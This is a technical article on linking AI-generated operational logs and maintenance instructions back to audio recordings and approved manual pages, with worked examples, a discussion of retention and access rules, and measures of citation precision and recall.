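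The record should show the source of each speaker's name. A roster shows who was on duty at a desk, but a trainee may have been wearing the headset. If the record gives only a name, a later reader can't tell whether someone recognised the voice or guessed from the roster.

### The record for breaker 412

For the controller who said "Do not close breaker four one two", the stored data might look like this, with invented identifiers and times:

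| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Recording | File REC-0871, channel 3, controller's headset, begins at 14:00:00.0, checksum begins 9f3ac1 |
| Instruction | Utterance U-0418, controller, 1,927.4 to 1,929.9 s, machine text "Do close breaker four one two" |
| Word times | "Do" from 1,927.4 s, "close" from 1,928.1 s, "breaker" from 1,928.5 s, "four" from 1,929.0 s, "one" from 1,929.3 s, "two" from 1,929.6 s |
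| Reply | Utterance U-0419, technician, 1,930.6 to 1,932.3 s, machine text "Not closing four one two" |
| Log statement | "14:32: Technician told to close breaker 412" |
| Links from the statement | U-0418 and U-0419 |
| Playback | 1,922.4 to 1,937.3 s |
| Correction | U-0418 should read "Do not close breaker four one two", entered at 15:10 by the checker, who had played the audio |

The instruction began at 14:32:07.4, which is 1,927.4 seconds after 14:00. "Do" lasts 0.7 seconds, longer than any other word in the sentence, a small sign that something is missing.

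To create the links, the system can number each utterance in the transcript it gives the language model and tell the model to cite those numbers after every statement. Software then looks up each cited utterance's time in the stored record. The model can't invent a time because it never writes one, but it can still cite the wrong utterance.

The log statement needs a link to the transcript, which in turn needs a link to the audio. The first link lets a checker read the relevant words in a second or two. If the transcript and the log disagree, the language model made the mistake. Here the log matches the transcript of the instruction, so a checker who stopped there would accept it, but the audio shows that the recogniser dropped a word. With only a direct link from the log to the audio, the checker could still find the error but couldn't tell which program had caused it, and other summaries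 made from the same faulty transcript might go uncorrected.

The link also includes the technician's reply, which gives the checker another chance to catch the error. *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols*, a North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) standard for the high-voltage grid, requires people who receive a spoken instruction either to repeat it, though not necessarily word for word, or to ask for it again. The sender then confirms a correct repetition. Software could flag this entry without any audio, because the log has "close" and the reply has "not closing".

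In the example, playback starts five seconds before the instruction and stops five seconds after the reply. A fixed margin is simple, but playback can begin in the middle of a sentence. It would be safer to start with the previous utterance and end with the next one, with a minimum margin of five seconds on each side. The player should also let the checker keep listening, since a condition or a change of plan may come later.

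The checker has to understand what they hear. Yun and colleagues point out that even someone with perfect hearing can't fully follow launch control talk without knowing the work. The same is probably true of substation talk, so a general typist is a poor choice of checker.

### What existing products offer

Abridge sells software that writes clinical notes from conversations between clinicians and patients, and links the notes to the recordings. According to the company's help page, a clinician can highlight any text in a note to see the matching passage of the transcript and play the audio. A statement in a log needs the same links. The help page gives no figures for how often the software finds the right passage. This is likely to be harder for a log, which covers a whole shift on several channels, than for a single consultation.

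Emergency call centres can buy similar software for transcripts. Motorola Solutions' *CommandCentral Smart Transcription*, a fact sheet from August 2024, describes software that transcribes emergency calls as they happen, plays back the audio, and attaches an automatic summary to the transcript when the call ends. The fact sheet does not mention links from individual statements in the summary. The software also translates Spanish calls into English. A supervisor who speaks only English can play these calls but cannot tell whether the translation is right.

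The consultancy Capgemini built a trial system for Network Rail to judge whether safety calls between signallers and track workers followed the rules. Capgemini's *On track to the future* (2024) reports that the developers started with 200 recorded calls and the railway's communications manual. The software transcribed calls and scored them for clarity, completeness, compliance and focus, and Network Rail used it regularly for three months. Capgemini says the software detected missing information well and coped with background noise, but gives no error rates. The report also doesn't describe a way to open the audio from a score, which a supervisor would need to find out whether the speaker or the software had left something out.

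The NASA system had the opposite strengths, with published error rates and a screen for human revision. Its word error rate was 18%, compared with 31% for Google's service at the time. The researchers had trained it on speech from nine laboratory colleagues reading 575 sentences from mission control, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform during a real launch, and recognisers have improved much since 2018. The revision screen is more relevant today. The software saved its transcript and speaker labels in a simple table, which people could edit. The edited version went back to the server, where it also helped improve the recogniser's language model.

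### Storing corrections beside the first output

Yun and colleagues do not describe keeping the recogniser's first output after someone edits it. This may not matter much for a table used only to improve a recogniser, but it can matter a great deal in an operational record. Suppose a colleague takes over the desk at 14:45, reads in the log that the technician was to close breaker 412, and has it closed at 14:50. At 15:10 a checker corrects the log. If the correction replaces the old text, an investigator will find a written order not to close the breaker and will conclude that the colleague ignored it.

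The system should therefore always keep the machine's text and add each correction as a new entry with the time, the person's name and the stretch of audio they played. Readers see the corrected version first and can open the original text. Paper logs already work much like this. In the U.S. Department of Energy's sample log, the operator who found the wrong pump number corrected it in a new entry.

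A correction to the transcript also has to reach everything that depends on it. Because the log statement cites U-0418, software can follow the link backwards and list every log entry and summary based on that utterance. A person should then review them. Rewriting them automatically would be risky, because a statement may also depend on other utterances and the program can make mistakes.

If a control room later runs an old recording through a better recogniser, it should keep the new transcript alongside the old one, under its own version number. Links that store times in the audio will still work with the new transcript, but links that store word positions, such as "word 212 of the transcript", will point to the wrong words if the new recogniser adds or drops an earlier word.

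Keeping the first output also shows how often the recogniser makes mistakes in that room. The number of corrections is only a minimum estimate, because it excludes errors that nobody noticed.

### How long the recording lasts

Many operational recordings are deleted within weeks. The FAA keeps them for 45 days by default. The FAA's *Retention of ATC Facility Voice Recordings and Flight Progress Strips* (1965) announced a cut from 30 days to 15, because people rarely consulted older recordings unless there had been an accident or incident, and the cut would save thousands of dollars a year. Facilities now keep recordings of unusually long tarmac delays for one year and recordings of hijackings for at least three years, and they may delete the hijacking recordings only with permission. Separate orders cover accidents and other incidents.

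For the North American grid, the NERC standard requires voice recordings to be kept for at least 90 days. The US energy regulator approved this version of the standard (FERC, 2015). A later review, NERC's *SER Evidence Retention Recommendations* (2020), also suggested a rolling three months for recordings, because they take up a lot of computer storage.

That argument seems weak for speech. Uncompressed telephone-quality audio takes about 8,000 bytes a second, or 0.69 gigabytes a day for each channel. Recording twenty channels continuously for 90 days takes about 1.2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Backups and administration add to the cost, but privacy is a better reason than storage for deleting recordings.

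Network Rail's *Corporate Records Retention Schedule* (2017) instead applies the longest retention period when legal, regulatory, operational or other needs call for different ones. The periods themselves are in a separate schedule, so anyone who links to Network Rail's recordings has to look up the entry for voice recordings there. Network Rail's *National Operating Procedure (NOP) 2.16* (2020) covers how recordings are collected and preserved after an accident or incident, or when an outside party asks for them.

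All these rules allow the audio to be deleted before the record made from it. Under the NERC standard, grid companies must keep evidence other than recordings for the current calendar year and the previous one. For an emergency instruction given on 2 January 2026, a company may delete the recording in early April 2026 but must keep its other evidence until the end of 2027. The standard accepts a time-stamped transcript of a recording as evidence that the sender confirmed the receiver's repetition, and it doesn't distinguish between transcripts made by people and by machines. If speech recognition software added a "that's correct" that nobody said, the transcript could serve as false proof of compliance for almost 21 months after the recording, the only means of checking it, was deleted.

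One solution is to copy the linked stretch of audio and keep it for as long as the log entry. The 15-second clip for the breaker entry takes up about 120 kilobytes. At 100 entries a day, a year of such clips takes up less than 5 gigabytes. But clips seldom reveal omissions, so anyone looking for those needs the full recording, which an FAA facility normally keeps for 45 days.

After the audio is deleted, the link should show the date of deletion and whether anyone had compared the statement with the recording before then. After an incident, staff need to stop the automatic deletion of the transcript, its corrections and the link data as well as the audio, because an investigator may need to know what people could read at the time.

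Some products may delete the audio as soon as they finish the transcript. The links then lead only to machine-written text, which no one can check against what people said. Abridge's help page covers how to play the audio but not how long the company keeps it. A buyer should get the audio's retention period in writing and compare it with the log's.

### Who may listen

Some people who can read a linked log may have no right to hear the recordings. When Network Rail introduced remote access to train-radio recordings, only its own trained and authorised staff could use it. Train companies had to request recordings, mainly after accidents, incidents or operational irregularities (Network Rail, *Access to GSM-R Voice Recordings*, 2014). A linked log can enforce such a rule by checking permission each time someone presses play. Readers without permission would still see the transcript, the time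 and whether an authorised person had listened, and could request the audio if they doubted an entry.

The U.S. Code forbids the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, from releasing audio from cockpit voice recorders, but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant. Similar rules apply to recordings from trains and other surface vehicles, including conversations between crews and their company's communication centre. The public therefore cannot check these transcripts against the audio.

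This protection failed in May 2026, when the NTSB was investigating the crash of UPS flight 2976 in Louisville, Kentucky, which had killed 15 people. According to WBJB's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR, investigators were trying to identify an unexplained ringing sound on the cockpit recording. They made spectrograms, pictures of how loud each frequency is from moment to moment, and the NTSB put them on its website. An engineer pointed out online that people might be able to turn the pictures back into sound. One reader with no background in audio did so in about ten minutes, using AI tools to write the code, and others posted their versions.

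The board then took its entire public docket system offline and confirmed in NTSB's *Docket Status* that people had reconstructed approximations of the cockpit audio. By the end of May it had restored most of the dockets, including the one for the UPS crash, but 41 were still under review. The engineer said the pilots sounded calmer in the reconstructed audio than they had seemed in the transcript. That is one person's impression of an approximate copy, and the board's chair called the posts "manipulated". Still, a transcript cannot easily convey tone of voice, which an investigator may need to judge whether "okay" was a confirmation or a question.

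The same weakness could affect a system for checking transcripts. Speech recognisers convert audio into numbers much like those used to draw a spectrogram, and some audio players show a spectrogram next to the text to help people find words. If the spectrogram is detailed enough, a reader who isn't allowed to play the recording may be able to save the image and rebuild the speech from it. The access rules for the audio therefore have to cover spectrograms and the recogniser's intermediate files too.

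## Linking a maintenance instruction to the manual

Unlike a recording, a manual has section numbers, page numbers and numbered steps that a link can point to. Finding the right manual is harder. Procedures for two models of the same pump may differ by a single step, and last year's revision looks much like this year's, so a link can open a page that seems right but is for another model or out of date. Most of the safeguards against this have to be set up before a technician asks a question.

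### Which documents to admit

Aircraft technicians have to follow approved data. Ha and colleagues count the manufacturer's manual as approved data, along with service bulletins (a manufacturer's notices of changes or extra inspections) and airworthiness directives (binding orders from an aviation authority). A maintenance assistant should search only approved documents. If someone adds training slides or an old scan from an email, the search program will rank them by how well they match the question, whether or not anybody approved them. Technicians' own notes can be very useful, but they belong in a separate, clearly labeled collection.

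The system should store each file unchanged, with a checksum, just as a control room should store its audio. Links should open that file, not text that software has extracted from it. When Ha and colleagues had a language model write test questions and answers from the Cessna 172 manual, they found several typing errors in the result. Such an error is usually harmless in a sentence about cleaning, but in a part number it could send a technician to the wrong part.

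The search may miss a bulletin that lowers the torque for a pump cover if the bulletin doesn't closely resemble the technician's question. One of the few safeguards is to show the bulletin whenever the system retrieves a manual section that the bulletin changes, so the person who admits the bulletin should also record those sections.

### What to store with each passage

Search programs usually work on passages and not whole documents. Once software has cut a passage out of a manual, the passage may no longer show which revision it came from or which equipment it covers, so the system has to store these facts with it. For the valve actuators with the stronger spring, from serial number 501 upwards, the stored data might look like this, with invented details:

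| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Document | Actuator manual VA-20, checksum begins 4be07c |
| Revision | 7, in force since 2 March 2026, replaces revision 6 |
| Effectivity | Serial numbers 501 and up |
| Location | Section 4.3, "Spring removal", steps 1 to 9, printed pages 4-17 to 4-19, PDF pages 88 to 90 |
| Belongs with the passage | Warning before step 1, Figure 4-6, Table 4-2 |
| Changed by | Service bulletin 14, which replaces step 6 |
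| Position of each step | Corners of a rectangle on the page image |

The software needs the PDF page number to open the file, and a technician with a paper copy needs the printed one. Aircraft manuals are easier to link to because many share a numbering system. Three pairs of digits identify the system, subsystem and unit, and each kind of work, such as troubleshooting or inspection, has its own block of 100 page numbers. Figure numbers are less reliable. In the Cessna manual, every chapter has a "Figure 201", so a link to a figure also has to store the chapter.

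Ha and colleagues point out that the system has to process the manual again when the manufacturer issues a new revision. Their copy of the Cessna manual is dated 1 July 2007, so an assistant built on it lacks any later changes. The system should stop searching the old revision on the day the new one takes effect, but should keep it readable because the maintenance history links to it. An investigator who asks why a technician used a certain torque in February needs to see the page as it stood then.

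If step 6 changes, software can follow the stored links backwards, as it does after a transcript is corrected, and list the job cards that a planner should review. It should compare the text of each step rather than whole pages, because one added paragraph can move everything after it to a different page. If a revision takes effect halfway through a job, the system should tell the technician what has changed. Otherwise, a technician who has finished step 5 of the old procedure could unknowingly continue with step 6 of the new one.

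### Warnings, headings and figures that get separated

A program that cuts a manual into pieces of equal length can put a warning in one piece and the step it applies to in the next. Someone who asks about the step then gets an answer without the warning. Splitting the manual by page is safer, but procedures can also continue onto the next page.

Ha and colleagues found that their own system, which treats every page as a separate image, can retrieve the start of a procedure without its caution. They asked what caution applies when a technician installs a GIA63, an avionics unit, in its rack. The procedure begins on page 333 of the PDF, two pages of figures follow, and the caution is on page 336. The system retrieved page 333, a page from elsewhere in the manual about installing the same unit, and three pages about air data computers that only mentioned the GIA63. The researchers noticed that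 the caution was missing because their question asked for it, but a technician who asked only how to install the unit would have had no reason to look for one.

It is better to record where each procedure begins and ends when the document enters the collection than to add neighbouring pages to each search result. If the search finds any part of a procedure, the system can then pass the whole procedure to the language model and show it to the technician. In this case, adding one page on each side would have brought in pages 332 and 334, and adding two would have reached page 335, still one page short of the caution.

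Tables can be split in a similar way. If a torque table fills two passages, the second may contain a row of numbers without the column headings, the units or the footnote about lubricated threads. The software should repeat the headings, units and footnotes in every passage it makes from a table. Storing each page as an image avoids the problem only if the table fits on one page.

A figure can be hard to find when the words that describe it are on another page. Ha and colleagues searched for the drawing that shows where a certain attitude sensor is installed. The drawing's page was titled "Forward Avionics Equipment Installation" and did not name the sensor, and the procedure only referred to Figure 201. The search returned the procedure but not the drawing. If the system resolves such references when it processes the manual, it can store the drawing's page with the procedure and retrieve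 both together.

### Filtering by serial number first

The system should discard passages for other equipment before it searches. Suppose a manual has eight versions of a procedure, one for each range of serial numbers, and they differ by only a step or two. All eight match the question about equally well, so their ranking is close to chance. If the search returns five passages and the software then removes those that don't apply, the right version will have been among the five only about

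5 / 8 ≈ 63%

of the time. If the software removes the other seven versions first, the search can't confuse them with the right one.

An effectivity statement can be complicated, such as "501 to 740 and 752 onwards, except units with modification 12". A language model could misread this, so a person should enter it as data when admitting the document, and an ordinary program should compare it with the serial number. If a passage has no effectivity statement, the system should mark it as unknown and not assume it applies to everything.

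The serial number should come from the work order or a scan of the nameplate, since technicians may not think to include it in a question. Equipment registers can also be wrong. If someone replaced actuator 488 with a spare last year and never updated the register, the filter will choose the wrong procedure. The answer should therefore show the serial number the system used, so that the technician can compare it with the one on the equipment.

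Little evidence supports this part of the design. Ha and colleagues' published example questions don't include a serial number, and a follow-up study by two of the same researchers covered only one engine model. Neither study shows how often an assistant would choose the procedure for the wrong variant.

### Searching and writing the answer

Vector search helps when technicians and manuals use different words. One aircraft manufacturer may call a part a "washer" and another a "spacer", and a keyword search for one term misses the other. A maintenance assistant should also use exact search, which is better for part numbers because two numbers that differ by one digit can have very similar vectors.

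In the Cessna study, the results depended heavily on what the question was about:

| Type of question | Right pages ranked first | Right pages in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 77.5% | 100% |
| Cautions and safety notes | 77.5% | 94.5% |
| Procedures | 73.5% | 95.0% |
| Diagrams | 47.3% | 84.0% |

Each type had 100 questions. The system gives the top five pages to the language model, so the last column matters most for the answer. Across all types, about 7% of the right pages were missing from the top five. If every question had one right page, the model would have to answer about seven of every 100 questions without it. The real number may be higher, because the test questions were written by a language model that was given the manual. Some of them use the manual's exact terms, such as "GIA63 Integrated Avionics Unit", where a technician might ask about "the box behind the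 panel".

Missing pages are especially harmful when the model answers anyway, as it did with the VHF antenna. The model should be able to reply that it found no suitable passage, and software can sometimes enforce this. If the system records whether each passage is a procedure, a drawing or a table, it can block a list of steps when it has retrieved only drawings. That rule might well have prevented the antenna answer.

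Ha and colleagues also report that, on a sample of 100 questions, the answers were 87.2% similar to the reference answers. The measure, BERTScore, converts the words of both texts into vectors, pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text, and averages the similarities, so 87.2% is not the share of answers that were correct. A correct answer about a torque range scored 86.6%. An answer about towing the aircraft by hand scored 87.8%, although it began with a method that the reference answer doesn't contain. One wrong unit in a long answer changes very few words, so a dangerous instruction can still get a high score.

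### Citing passages in the answer

The simplest way to make links is to number the manual's passages and tell the language model to cite a number after each step, value and caution. Software then looks up the document, revision and page of each cited passage, just as it looks up the times of cited utterances in a transcript. This takes almost no extra computation. The numbers have to be permanent identifiers, unlike the "Image 1" in the answer about fuel injection nozzles.

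Commercial assistants for nuclear plants offer similar links. Atomic Canyon, a US software company, has offered its assistant NIVA, which gives inline citations in its answers, across the US nuclear fleet since August 2026. The Diablo Canyon plant in California uses Neutron, a related product. Inline citations are convenient, but they don't show how the software chose them or whether each cited passage supports the sentence before it. There seem to be no published independent tests of these citations, so a plant that wants to know how often they are right has to measure this itself.

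A plant should also check what kind of document a citation leads to. A report shared across the industry may explain why a type of valve sticks, but it isn't the approved procedure for that valve at that plant. An assistant that searches both kinds of document should label each citation as an industry report or a plant procedure, and should show the revision of any plant procedure it cites.

This method's weakness is that the model chooses citations the way it chooses words, by what is likely to come next. It may cite a passage on the right subject that lacks the specific value. It may also write a step from its training and attach the closest available citation. Asking for a citation after every sentence can make this worse, because the model has to cite something even where nothing fits.

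### Matching the finished answer to the manual

A separate program can instead take the finished answer, split it into statements and look for a passage that supports each one. This works with any assistant, including one whose inner workings the buyer can't change. The program can also flag statements it finds no support for, which makes it useful for catching unfounded text.

The program finds text that resembles the statement, which may not be the text that the model used. If an answer contains "tighten the bolts to 25 N·m", a manual may have a dozen lines that match it almost perfectly, each for a different cover. A technician who opens the wrong line will still see the words and number from the answer. The serial number filter removes lines for other models but not lines for other parts of the same pump, so the program should also compare the section heading and the part name.

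In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) tested how well software can find the text behind an answer. They used 500 questions from each of five collections covering scientific papers, Wikipedia, legal contracts and medical texts. They gave a language model the original question and only the sentences the software had selected, then checked whether the model produced the same answer as it had from the full text.

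When a program selected the 5% of the text most similar in meaning, the model gave the same answer for 24% to 46% of the questions, depending on the collection. With 10% of the text, the range was 49% to 78%. The researchers also gave three language models the question, the answer and the numbered sentences, and asked which sentences had contributed to the answer. The best model, GPT-4o, chose sentences that reproduced the answer in about 74% of cases on average, and the weakest did so in about 53%.

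Those models are now old, and newer ones may choose better. The test also doesn't directly measure whether the selected sentences support the answer, since a model might change its answer even when those sentences would convince a person. Still, an assistant that cites passages as it writes has a similar task, and there is no good reason to trust its choices without testing them.

### Copying the manual's own words

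Many errors enter through rewording, so another approach is to prevent it. In *SEBRAG* (2025), a French project on aircraft maintenance, a language model uses a tool that extracts a piece of text from the document, so the answer consists of the document's own words. In a simple version, the model gives the first and last few words of a passage, and ordinary software copies everything between them. The link needs no guesswork because the software copies from a known position in the manual. Another program can compare the copy with the manual character by character.

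A system that only copies passages from the manual can't turn newton-metres into pound-feet or make up a part number. But it can copy the wrong passage, such as the torque for a neighbouring cover, or stop too early. If the manual's instruction is "Tighten to 25 N·m. If the gasket is new, tighten again after one hour", a system that copies only the first sentence quotes the manual exactly but leaves out the second tightening that a new gasket needs.

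Copying also doesn't suit every question. A technician may ask whether two procedures can be done in the same shutdown, and no sentence in the manual answers that. Drawings have no sentences to copy. An answer that joins exact copies from several pages can still put them in the wrong order.

The *SEBRAG* researchers tested the method on aerospace maintenance data and consider it promising for highly technical work that demands precision. *A Substring Extraction-Based RAG Method for Minimising Hallucinations in Aircraft Maintenance Question Answering* (2025), by Signé, Boughanem and colleagues, has a very similar title and purpose. According to Ha and colleagues, its method works only with text. This is a considerable limit in maintenance, where technicians also rely on diagrams and tables. The case for copying rests more on the errors it rules out than on measured results.

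### Finding the smallest passage that gives the same answer

Lin and colleagues developed BLIP, a method that checks every link it produces. It looks for a set of sentences from which the same language model gives the same answer as from the full text. The set must be minimal, so that removing any one sentence changes the answer. BLIP needs no access to the model's internals, because it only queries the model and compares its answers.

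BLIP works in two stages. It first cuts the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by how closely they match the question and answer. It gives the model the best block, then the best two, and so on, until the answer matches the original one. If about eight blocks aren't enough, it switches to a faster search that halves the range each time. In the second stage, it removes sentences from the remaining text, starting at the end, and asks the question again after each removal. It leaves a sentence out if the answer stays the same. For longer texts, it removes two, four or more sentences at a time as long as the answer doesn't change. It repeats the process until it can't remove anything else.

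This is much faster than removing one sentence at a time from the full text, which took more than two hours on documents of about 9,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). BLIP's recommended version took 4 to 10 seconds and cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the question. The passages contained 3% to 11% of the text on average. By design, they always reproduced the answer.

BLIP also did well when the researchers knew which evidence was right. They tested it with 100 questions on each of two large tables, one about films and one about restaurants. BLIP found exactly the right rows for at least 96% of the questions, while language models that had to name the rows got them right for between 58% and 83%. This is encouraging for torque tables, although those often have nested headings and footnotes that a plain table of restaurants lacks.

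For maintenance, the trouble is the word "minimal". Suppose a technician asks what torque the cover bolts need, and the model answers "25 N·m" from a passage of five sentences. BLIP would test them from the last to the first:

| Sentence removed | Answer from the remaining text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5. "Record the work in the pump log." | 25 N·m | Stays out |
| 4. "Tighten the cover bolts to 25 N·m." | No torque given | Goes back in |
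| 3. "Fit the cover with a new gasket." | 25 N·m | Stays out |
| 2. "Caution: Do not tighten the bolts while the pump is hot." | 25 N·m | Stays out |
| 1. "This procedure applies to serial numbers 501 and up." | 25 N·m | Stays out |

BLIP keeps only sentence 4, which is enough to reproduce the answer. It drops the caution and the effectivity because neither changes the number. A maintenance system should therefore always show the full page and use BLIP's result to decide what to highlight on it.

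The method also can't show that an answer is right. If the model misreads a value, it may misread it the same way in the shorter text. The link then opens at the misread value, where a careful person can see the mistake. A worse case is possible if the model learned a common torque value in training, because it could in principle give the same answer from a sentence that doesn't contain the value, or from no text at all.

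Some answers depend on a whole document, so no short passage can support them. Lin and colleagues give the example of the average of the numbers 1 to 5. The number 3 alone has the same average, so BLIP could return it as the evidence. In maintenance, the same thing could happen when someone asks whether a procedure needs any special tools. If the answer is no, a model might give the same answer from almost any single step, but a link to that step wouldn't show that the other steps need no special tools.

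In a user study of BLIP, eight people looked at police reports, legal documents, scientific papers and financial documents, with three questions about each. They saw BLIP's passage for one question, passages from an ordinary similarity search for another, and no passage for the third. They rated BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness and the search results 3.1. They found that BLIP's passages contained the right amount of information in 82% of cases, compared with about 21% for the search results. Without a passage, they typically tried two keyword searches and skimmed about 18 matches.

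The study measured what people thought of the passages, not how many wrong answers they caught, and none of the documents was a maintenance manual. The participants' complaints may apply to manuals better than their ratings do. One passage listed an officer under "use of force details" as the reporting officer, which left it unclear whether he had used force himself. Similarly, a technician who sees only "tighten to 25 N·m" can't tell which part to tighten if its name was in the sentence before. Participants also wanted the important words highlighted, and the researchers suggest a control for showing more or less of the surrounding text.

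These methods work best in combination. Torque values, part numbers and cautions are short and have to be exact, so the system should copy them. The model can explain why a step matters in its own words and cite a passage, and a separate program can check the explanation against that passage. BLIP's extra seconds and cost are easiest to justify for instructions that many people will reuse, such as a standard job card, because the system has to compute the passage only once.

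### Returning the approved task

For many jobs, the safest assistant uses the technician's question to search for the approved task and opens it in the manual, without writing any text of its own. The technician reads the source directly, so no links are needed. The technician only has to confirm that it is the right task for the equipment, which is much quicker than checking ten generated steps.

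Linking an instruction to the manual would take little extra work for a system like the one for the Cessna 172, which already retrieves pages before it writes. On an ordinary processor, retrieval took 11.9 seconds on average and writing another 5.0. The system ranked the right page first only about 69% of the time, so it should offer a short list and let the technician choose. Each entry should show the task's title, effectivity and revision so the technician can tell similar tasks apart.

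According to Ha and colleagues, Jo's *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (2026; MRO stands for maintenance, repair and overhaul) reported a 98% reduction in the time technicians spent searching manuals, with savings for both new and experienced technicians. Such a large saving would remove one of the main reasons for generating an answer, but a fast search can still lead a technician to the wrong task.

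Manuals often don't list the hand tools needed for an approved task, so technicians estimate bolt sizes from experience and walk back to the tool store when they are wrong. Ha and Islam (2026), in *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG*, added tool suggestions to the same kind of system, this time for a Lycoming aircraft engine whose maintenance manual and parts catalogue total 279 pages.

The list of tools comes from a table the researchers built, not from the language model. For each task in the manual, they found each bolt, screw and plug in the parts catalogue and used standard size tables to look up the tool. A 3/8-inch bolt, for example, needs a 9/16-inch wrench. When a technician asks a question, the language model writes an answer from the retrieved pages. A program then looks for a section or task name in that answer and returns the matching tools from the researchers' table.

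The researchers tested the program on eight questions. It listed the right tools for six, but its lists were incomplete for the other two, one about cleaning and one about crankcase maintenance, where two special tools were missing. Both questions were about a whole section, but the program matched each answer to a single task within it and left out the tools for the other tasks. The researchers attribute this to the wording of the answers, which didn't consistently name the section or the task. The program could avoid the omissions by using the section number stored with the retrieved pages. Eight questions are enough to show that the idea works, but not to estimate how often it fails.

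For one of the six questions counted as successes, about removing a cylinder, the system listed all the right tools but retrieved only part of the procedure because it continued on the next page. A technician would have received incomplete steps, and the full tool list could easily have made them look complete.

Tool suggestions also need more than one link. If the system suggests a 9/16-inch wrench, the manual shows which bolt the technician has to remove, the parts catalogue gives the bolt's size, and a size table gives the wrench that fits it. The manual page mentions neither the size nor the tool. The system should link to all three sources, or label the suggestion as worked out by the software and not stated in the manual.

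### Opening the page

When a technician follows a link, the system should open an image of the original page with the linked passage marked. Showing only extracted text would hide any extraction errors and lose the layout of tables and drawings. *Query Your Handbooks* describes a system for industrial plant manuals that answers questions with links to the original documents, after extensive processing of those documents. Linking to a single step requires this preparation, because the position of each step on the page has to be recorded.

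The marking should leave the rest of the page visible, including any caution above the marked line. The document's title, revision and effectivity should stay on screen next to the equipment's serial number while the technician scrolls. Warnings that apply to the whole procedure should also stay visible, because they may appear several pages before the step the technician is reading.

If a statement has no link, the system should make that obvious, for example with the words "not found in the manual". Otherwise a technician may assume that the link beside the previous step covers it.

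The viewer also has to work where the equipment is. Ha and colleagues note that a web version of their system would need a stable network connection, which a technician inside a tank or at a remote pumping station may not have. The device can store the pages for the day's work orders in advance, but it has to check for new revisions when it reconnects. Printing the section, page and step beside each instruction also lets the technician check it against a current paper manual.

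## Testing whether the links are right

Software will get some links wrong however it chooses them, so a plant or control room should measure how many are wrong before anyone relies on them. Someone who knows the work can take a sample of finished records, open every link, and decide whether the passage or recording supports the statement.

### Link precision and link recall

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures for search engines that write answers with citations. Both also work for provenance links:

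link precision = links that support their statement / all links

link recall = statements that their links fully support / all statements

To judge whether the cited webpages supported a sentence, their reviewers put "According to cited webpages" in front of it and asked whether a reader would agree with the result. A technician can check a maintenance instruction the same way, by putting "According to page 88 of the actuator manual" in front of it.

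Suppose an assistant writes an instruction with 10 statements and 12 links:

| Statements | Links | Links that support | Statements fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with one good link each | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 that need two passages each | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 with the wrong unit, linked to a step and a table | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 linked to an unrelated page | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 with no link | 0 | 0 | 0 |
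| **Total: 10** | **12** | **9** | **7** |

The link precision is 9/12 = 75%, and the link recall is 7/10 = 70%.

Some statements need links to two passages. For example, a statement might give both a torque and the order in which to tighten the bolts, while the manual gives the torque in a table and the order in a step. Although neither passage is enough alone, Liu and colleagues count both links as supporting because together the passages cover the whole statement.

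Either measure can be high even when the links are useless. If the software linked every statement to every page of the manual, recall would be close to 100% and precision close to zero. If it kept only the link most likely to be right, precision could be 100% and recall 10%. Liu and colleagues also combine the two into one number, their harmonic mean, which is 72% here. A plant should report precision and recall separately, because a missing link takes up a technician's time, while a wrong one can mislead the technician.

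Liu and colleagues counted each sentence as one statement, so a sentence with one wrong value out of six would fail as a whole. Counting each value, part number, step and caution separately is better for maintenance instructions.

Links that nobody needs can also produce high precision. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* is in a coma. The answer has five citations on the words "novel" and "the choice", and none on "three months". An assistant could similarly link the pump's name in every sentence but not the torque value. Testers should therefore also calculate both measures for torque values, part numbers and cautions alone.

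Twelve links are far too few to estimate precision reliably. With 9 of 12 links right, the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from about 43% to 95%. With 225 of 300 right, it runs from about 70% to 80%. Links in the same record often fail together, so the 300 links should come from many records.

### Scoring the place separately

Liu and colleagues group pages that contradict a statement with irrelevant pages, because neither kind supports the statement. But a contradicting page is much more useful to someone looking for errors. If the instruction gives "25 lb·ft" and the link opens the table with "25 N·m", the checker sees the mistake in seconds. If the link opens a page about paint, the checker learns only that the link is bad.

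*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a position paper on AI research assistants, argues that links should reveal contradictions and make checking easy. A test that measures only whether passages support the statements linked to them would penalise software for linking a wrong statement to the passage that contradicts it.

Testers should therefore also record whether each link opens the right place, meaning the part of the current source that deals with the matter. The 12 links in the example might divide like this:

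| | Supports the statement | Does not support the statement |
|---|---|---|
| **Right place** | 8 links, which let the checker confirm the statement | 2 links, which show the checker the correct unit |
| **Wrong place** | 1 link, to an old revision with the same torque as the instruction | 1 link, to an unrelated page |

Ten of the 12 links (83%) open the right place. The link to the old revision is the most dangerous because it counts as correct when calculating link precision, even if the current revision gives a different torque.

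To judge fairly whether a link leads to the right place, testers should find the right passage themselves before they open the link. For a recording, the playback has to include the whole utterance behind the statement. If a speech recogniser added an "okay" that nobody said, the right place is the point in the recording where the transcript puts the word, even though only fan noise can be heard there. A made-up step in an instruction has no right place in the manual, so testers should count such steps separately.

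### How often links have failed

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. The questions ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

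Answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations (correlation −0.96). The researchers suspect that some systems copied text from the cited pages, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant. Technicians need torque values and cautions copied from the source, so a plant should not choose an assistant by how helpful its answers seem.

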